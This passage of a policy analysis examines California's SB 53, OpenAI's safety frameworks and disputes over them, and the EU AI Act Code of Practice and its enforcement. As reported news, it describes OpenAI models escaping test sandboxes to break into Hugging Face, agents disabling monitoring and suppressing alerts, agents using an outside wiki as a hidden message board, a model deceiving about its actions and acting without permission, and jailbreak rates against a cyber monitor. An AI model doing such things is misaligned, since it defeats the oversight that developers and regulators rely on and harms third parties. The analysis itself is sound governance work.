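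Under SB 53, each large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets round human oversight. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk made under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information also meets the requirement.

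Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

| What SB 53 requires of a large developer | Kind of duty |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten topics | Reporting duty |
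| Implement the framework and comply with it | Performance duty, on terms the developer wrote |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Reporting duty |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Reporting duty |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Reporting duty, confidential |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reporting duty, confidential |
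| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework | Reporting duty |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for staff who report dangers or violations | Performance duty, on terms the law sets |

SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If the company with the unfinished patching system had promised in its framework to restore protection within a month of a jailbreak, it would violate the law even if it disclosed the gap openly. The same gap would not be a violation if the framework promised only to "work towards" rapid patching. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

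In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements SB 53. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. Under SB 53, the state therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists beside California's.

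### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. The word "misleading" means the rule covers more than false statements. A company that describes nine working safeguards but omits a tenth that failed may have written nothing untrue, but it could still have misled its readers.

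The rule has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a careless claim is not covered even if the developer believed it. The exception applies only to statements and does not protect a developer that fails to publish a report or follow its own framework, even by honest mistake.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements help because an investigator with a subpoena could later compare the two versions, but the law does not assign anyone to review the unredacted version routinely.

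A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million. AGORA's text does not define what counts as one violation, so it is hard to say how quickly penalties would add up. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under this law if they mislead the public, although the law prohibits them from doing so. The company makes the statements and pays any penalty, and no executive has to sign anything.

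An earlier version of the bill was stronger. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, removed the internal-use assessments from public view and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The loss of the audits is the most serious change, because a "trust but verify" law depends on someone checking compliance. Without auditors, that work falls to state officials, whistleblowers and anyone with time to compare a system card with a framework line by line. This last group has done the most visible work so far.

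### GPT-5.3-Codex and one row of a table

OpenAI rates its models under its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

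In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that carries out long programming tasks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to deserve the rating, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out.

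The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the rating triggered further safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes them as protections against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards applied only if a model with High cyber capability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

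The dispute comes down to one row of a table in the framework and a note in the system card.

| Place | Wording, in substance |
|---|---|
| Framework, capability column | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit large-scale cyberattacks |
| Framework, risk column | More and larger attacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass sandboxes and monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to track its other risks |
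| Framework, safeguards column | Require strong security, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| System card, note | The misalignment safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

The framework lists the condition about autonomy in its risk column but not in its safeguards column. In the system card, OpenAI applied the condition to the safeguards. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High rating alone was enough to require them, and it promised to make its intended meaning explicit in later versions.

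OpenAI's reading has some merit. The heading of the last column describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that depends on autonomy. It would be a little odd to require protection against a danger that, under the framework, can arise only if a second ability is also present.

The plain text favours the Midas Project. The safeguards column uses the word "require", and its entries carry conditions where OpenAI wanted them, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area. If autonomy were already an implied condition in the cybersecurity row, that row would largely repeat this entry, although one calls for safeguards and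 the other for a report on them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the new rules. Its reading is more useful than either side's because it predates the dispute and was not written to attack a model release. In its summary of the cybersecurity row, High capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy, though the post qualifies this with "probably". It therefore tentatively supports the Midas Project's view.

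### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is right, the next question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the relevant autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long sequence of actions without human direction. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and had relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies had not shown such autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

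The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous model, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints that the security lab Irregular gave it.

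OpenAI's defence is weaker on its standards of proof than on the wording of the table. The company assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, while conceding that its tests were weak. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

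OpenAI had begun monitoring its internal use of such models five months earlier, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed a model's actions after the fact. OpenAI wrote that it therefore could not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal safeguards report. This was a candid description of an unfinished control, but if the framework required that control, it was also close to an admission that OpenAI had released the model without it.

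SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for failing to comply with a framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". If the state challenged that sentence as misleading, OpenAI could answer that it had sincerely and reasonably believed the misalignment safeguards were not among them, and that it had explained its view later in the same document. The exception might well protect it. If the state instead alleged that OpenAI had not complied with its framework, a court would have to decide what the row in the table means.

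A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification of what it had always meant. Actually changing the framework before the release would have been easy and would have removed most of the legal risk, which is why Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

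### Gaps that OpenAI recorded before release

The argument about autonomy drew attention away from the misuse safeguards, which OpenAI agreed it had to have. The company hired outside attackers to test the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. In 1,375 hours, they submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak, of which six worked completely and 14 worked in part. In a second campaign of 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have.

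OpenAI concluded that the six jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated", given their nature and the other layers of protection. It also argued that the results showed how much effort an attacker needs, an average of about 229 hours of work for each complete jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI noted that its more skilled testing groups had also found jailbreaks faster than the others. Those groups are presumably more like the attackers that a cybersecurity safeguard has to stop.

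The system card ends with a list of residual risks, some of which belong there. A criminal might get past identity checks or split a large attack into small requests that each look harmless, and no patch will rule out either. Undiscovered jailbreaks are also a residual risk. The six jailbreaks that testers had already found, however, result from unfinished controls, and OpenAI gave no dates for fixing them or for finishing the internal monitoring.

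OpenAI does make it fairly clear who accepted all this. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and found that they sufficiently minimised the risk. The public system card summarises that report but omits details that might help attackers, so readers can see what the group decided but not the whole argument for it.

### Two frameworks and the missing risk tiers

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It is the company's official safety framework under SB 53 and also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down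 a model. For three of the four, OpenAI defined capability tiers from one to three.

In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not used the tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework.

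Readers lost more by this in some categories than in others, because OpenAI took many of the tiers from the older framework, sometimes word for word.

| Risk in the 2026 framework | Closest rating in the 2025 framework | What the reader loses without a tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High matches Tier 2 and Critical matches Tier 3 | Little more than the label |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High and Critical for biology and chemistry match Tiers 2 and 3 | Little more than the label |
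| Loss of control | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps with part of it | A rating of the model's autonomy and its ability to deceive |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Very little, since OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it |

The complaint therefore mainly concerns loss of control. In this category, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test and can get past monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that a model is evading human control. A model card organised around weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement does not show which loss-of-control tier a model is in.

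OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship similarly when it published the newer framework. That relationship explains why the system cards follow the older framework, but not why they lack a loss-of-control rating, because OpenAI named the newer framework as its framework under the California law.

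The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company a better defence, which its published reply did not use. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI committed itself to assigning every model a tier in each category, and to different mitigations at each tier. The text is looser. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", that the loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory, and that it will tailor mitigations to a model's capability. It did not write that it would publish a tier for each model.

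But OpenAI also wrote, without any such qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It said it documents the results of its assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. If the company did assess the three models for loss of control, the law required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. A system card without them is incomplete, which OpenAI could fix by adding a few pages. If it did not assess them, it may have failed to follow its framework, and its claim that it currently makes these estimates would be hard to defend. An outsider cannot tell which of these happened, and the state would have to ask OpenAI to find out.

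The second framework also changes what California can enforce. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI made some firm promises, including one to halt development in certain conditions. It now describes that document as covering practices that may go beyond current legal requirements, and the newer framework has no counterpart to the disputed row about misalignment safeguards. In the newer framework, OpenAI firmly promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not define "acceptable" in numbers. It promises to write down why each model's risk is acceptable and what might make that justification fail, but does not promise to publish this. It also promises a remediation plan if it finds that it has departed from the European code, but makes no equivalent promise for California.

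None of this is improper under SB 53, which lets companies choose their own terms. OpenAI must still avoid misleading statements about its older promises, because they also concern how it manages catastrophic risk. But if OpenAI breaks one of those promises and admits it, the state would have to argue that the two documents together form the binding framework in order to enforce it. OpenAI's statement that the documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" gives that argument some support.

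### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated at its highest level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI explained that this rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said earlier that Astra might reach this level, and it gave the rating after further tests.

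The 2025 framework is unusually strict at the Critical level. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development and release can go ahead once the company has written the standard and met it, so the rule is not a ban on Critical models.

OpenAI documented Astra's safeguards in the same announcement as its rating. One part covered protection against people who might misuse the model for cyberattacks, and another covered the alignment and monitoring of the model itself. In the February dispute, the company had argued that a High cyber rating alone did not require misalignment safeguards, but it treated them as part of what the Critical rating required.

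To check whether OpenAI kept to the rule, an outsider would need to know when the company first suspected that Astra was Critical, when it specified the standard, and whether training continued in between. A description of the safeguards at release shows only that they existed by then, but the promise was about the months before. The California law adds little, since it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. The internal-use summaries might contain the answer, but only the state receives them.

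OpenAI does sometimes act on the kind of evidence that a loss-of-control rating would summarise. Less than a month after Astra's release, it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an account from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI also outlined how it might make a safety case before training a new model. Mowshowitz thinks this would be far ahead of present practice if fully carried out, though perhaps still not enough. OpenAI was evidently measuring deception and overreach closely enough to compare one model with the next, which makes it harder to excuse the missing tiers as impracticable.

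### The Hugging Face intrusion and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21. The incident raises questions under SB 53 about whether OpenAI had to report it and whether the company had described its testing truthfully beforehand.

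The reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this last category covers the July intrusion, so an AI system can apparently break into another company's servers without clearly triggering California's reporting rule.

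OpenAI asked the state to close part of this gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it now wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose confidential information, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. These would be performance duties defined in the law itself, which SB 53 mostly lacks. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents.

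Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and added that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office was complaining that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents and that, as a result, nobody outside the company knew the full extent of the problem.

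The suit makes two claims, neither under SB 53. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 might in principle support the first claim. Press accounts of the complaint do not describe the claim as based on such a breach. They report allegations about misleading safety assurances and unauthorised access to other people's systems, and do not mention the missing risk tiers or the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

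Much of the case still concerns whether OpenAI's safety statements were true. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it. If a court accepted these allegations, the assurances would look much like the misleading statements about risk management that SB 53 forbids.

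The older laws have advantages for the state. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect each statement to catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of casualties or damage, and then overcome the good-faith exception. The only remedy would be a fine. In this suit, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines are smaller per violation, however. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

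The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. International Business Times UK reports that it cites the company's count of over 80 occasions when agents under test escaped its control. That count does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint also draws on a report from early October, in which OpenAI said that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In February the company had written that its internal monitoring could not prevent a model from subverting other safeguards. The February disclosure was accurate and identified the relevant kind of weakness, but it gave no date for fixing it.

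Other companies will probably study how the court treats such admissions. If a frank incident report mainly supplies material for a lawsuit, lawyers will advise their clients to write less frank ones, which would be a poor result for a state whose AI law depends on disclosure. But the state alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false; it is not suing the company for being frank. A company can hardly expect its later reports to protect it when they contradict its earlier promises.

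OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and built a framework for detecting when agents act against its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which is hard to reconcile with the state's complaint about unanswered questions. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

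## The EU Code of Practice: reporting to a regulator while work continues

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks from them, whereas California holds developers to safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. A company that follows the Code sends a regulator an argument that each model's remaining risk is acceptable, and must revise the argument if it weakens.

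### From the AI Act to the Code

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A small group of providers has heavier duties under Article 55 because their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists these duties as state-of-the-art evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

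Apart from incident reporting, these are mostly performance duties, but Article 55 is short and does not specify how much risk is too much. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code to fill in the detail. They published it on July 10, 2025, after more than 1,600 written submissions. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

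A company joins by sending the Commission a form signed by a senior executive or someone else with the authority to bind it. By signing, the company states that it intends to follow the Code, not that any particular safeguard works. Samwald and colleagues wrote that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, says that signing creates a presumption of compliance, which goes further than the text does.

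The European Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Other providers must show by other means that they comply, such as comparing their measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

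### What a Model Report must contain

Signatories write two main documents. The first is a company-wide safety framework, much like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The second is a Safety and Security Model Report, which they write before putting a model on the market.

| Part of the Model Report | What the provider must give the AI Office |
|---|---|
| The model | Its capabilities, how the company developed it, how people use it, and the principles it should follow |
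| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how the company reached its decision |
| Evidence | Risk estimates, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Safeguards | The safety and security measures in place, including the limitations of the safety measures |
| The next six months | How the company means to develop the model further, and which new safeguards it intends to add |
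| Outside reports | Any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any |
| Wider changes | Anything new that affects how well companies can manage risk, such as model reasoning that humans find harder to read |

The information requested in the second row is in substance a safety case. The request for conditions under which the reasoning would fail is especially useful, because the company must then name the defeaters in advance. If one later comes true, the company can hardly argue that it was irrelevant.

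To justify the risk, a provider first defines "systemic risk tiers" for each type of risk. These are measurable levels of capability, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate". Finally, it decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Most company policies leave out that last step.

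The provider must also include a safety margin in case its estimate is too low. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to show its full ability, or someone may bypass the safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks and the provider's limit is 50%. If earlier tests of this kind turned out to be 15 points too low, and new tools could add another 10 points, the provider should plan for 55%. The model then fails because 55% is over the limit. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the provider chooses the size of the margin as well as the limit.

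OpenAI's public framework may not meet these rules. If GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating puts it in the top tier for cyberattacks, the Code requires OpenAI to define a higher tier. The Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation, and the public framework has none. Neither point proves a breach, since the AI Office may hold a fuller version of the framework.

The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report. The Office can therefore check the evidence, unlike readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. The public sees less, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

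### When the risk is not acceptable

Under the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before it proceeds.

The company with the unfinished patching system would have to judge whether the risk is acceptable without that system, after allowing a margin for jailbreaks. If it is, the company can launch and describe the system as a planned improvement. If it is not, the company has to wait or narrow the release, even if it discloses everything to the AI Office. Under the Code, then, whether an unfinished control delays or limits a release depends on how much the safety argument relies on that control. This seems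 the right test, but its weakness is that the company applies it to itself.

The Code allows for unfinished work in a few other places. A framework may describe planned measures alongside existing ones. A company may phase in the required security measures as its models become more capable. At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed its own framework, record any lapses and the reasons for them, and write a remediation plan if it risks further lapses. This plan resembles a plan of action, but the Code does not require it to name an owner or a closing date for each item.

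A "marginal-risk" clause lets a developer accept more risk when rivals already offer comparably unsafe models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reserved some freedom to do this. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, in discussions with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said such a clause could apply only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The office had not yet settled on a method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

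The Code gives "ownership" of a risk to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or of product. A different executive, who must not run those activities, monitors how they manage the risk. A board committee oversees both, and internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, report on whether the arrangements are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses mainly on this division of roles, because companies most needed clarification there. The division separates the people who profit from a launch from some of the people who check it. But the AI Office, unlike the British offshore regulator, does not have to approve the safety argument before the launch.

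### Late reports and weakened justifications

A company must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report at once. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and describe changes in the wider risk landscape, but it may omit the test results, the outside reports, and the description of the model and its safeguards.

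Under the Code, a model can be on sale for about three weeks while the regulator has the company's conclusion but little of the evidence. The Code gives the company this extra time only to finish the document. Before the launch, the company must still have completed its full risk assessment, and any safeguards on which the acceptance decision depends must be working.

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, new capabilities or uses, better tests that show the old ones were inaccurate, and the occurrence of a failure condition that the company had listed. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an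 update at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

The deadline is vaguer when the bad news comes from outside the company, which should finish its update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five more business days to send it. Samwald and colleagues do not say whether sales must stop in the meantime, so a model could remain on sale for some weeks with its top claim unsupported.

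Separate deadlines for serious incidents partly make up for this. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks involving a model, with no minimum number of casualties. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits this category far more easily than it fits California's definition. Under the Code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make frank reports a little easier to write.

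### The first-year position

The Act's duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, barely three weeks after the Code came out, and no company could have put every measure in place by then. In response, the European Commission publicly promised that if signatories did not fully implement all their commitments at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith during the first year and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more guarded in a second set of answers, writing that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of something that takes time.

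Under the first wording, a company that signed and then did very little could expect a year without criticism. The second let the Office decide that a particular delay was not in good faith. Neither version called for companies to list unfinished work or say when they would finish it.

According to a speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, the Commission first offered the grace period to companies in private meetings and acknowledged it only after press reports. He argues that the Commission badly needed signatures to show that the Code was workable. It also gave up little by offering the grace period, because it had no power to fine these companies until August 2026 anyway. Still, for one year a regulator officially treated partial implementation as good enough if the company had signed the Code and was cooperating.

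That position lapsed on August 2, 2026. The Commission had said it would enforce full compliance with fines from then on, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as still the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. A signatory with an unfinished safeguard will therefore probably enter a dialogue with the Commission before being fined, but it can no longer rely on a published assurance.

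### What the AI Office can do

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers article by article.

| Article | Power | Use against an unfinished safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Find out what is missing and since when |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Test whether the safeguards work as described |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Force the company to finish the safeguard or stop selling |
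| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish the breach |

The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission can also fine a company for its answers to requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Because the fines cover incomplete answers, the Commission can fine a company for failing to mention a safeguard that works.

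Before ordering corrective measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make them binding. If a company offered to finish its patching system by June 1 and the Commission accepted, the company would have an enforceable duty to finish by that date. This procedure is closer to a proper plan of action than anything in the Code, but it is available only after the Commission has found cause for concern.

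### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq gives August 29, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, discussed them on LinkedIn. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received them about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Office sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work along with the requests.

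An early test of the incident rules came on September 5, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen notes that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not disclose when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Regnier said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

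dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that had received binding requests. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is a stricter view than the Code takes, since the Code lets a company sell a dangerous model if its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

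Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, over incidents in which their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says that the replies came on November 24 and that the Commission has imposed no penalties so far.

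Any such case will have to address the Act's exemptions for research. The models were in internal tests when they escaped, so the companies could argue that the Act did not yet apply. However, both companies signed the Code, which has signatories assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no new obligations, so the Commission would need to show that the Act imposes this duty.

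### Who decides what "safe" means

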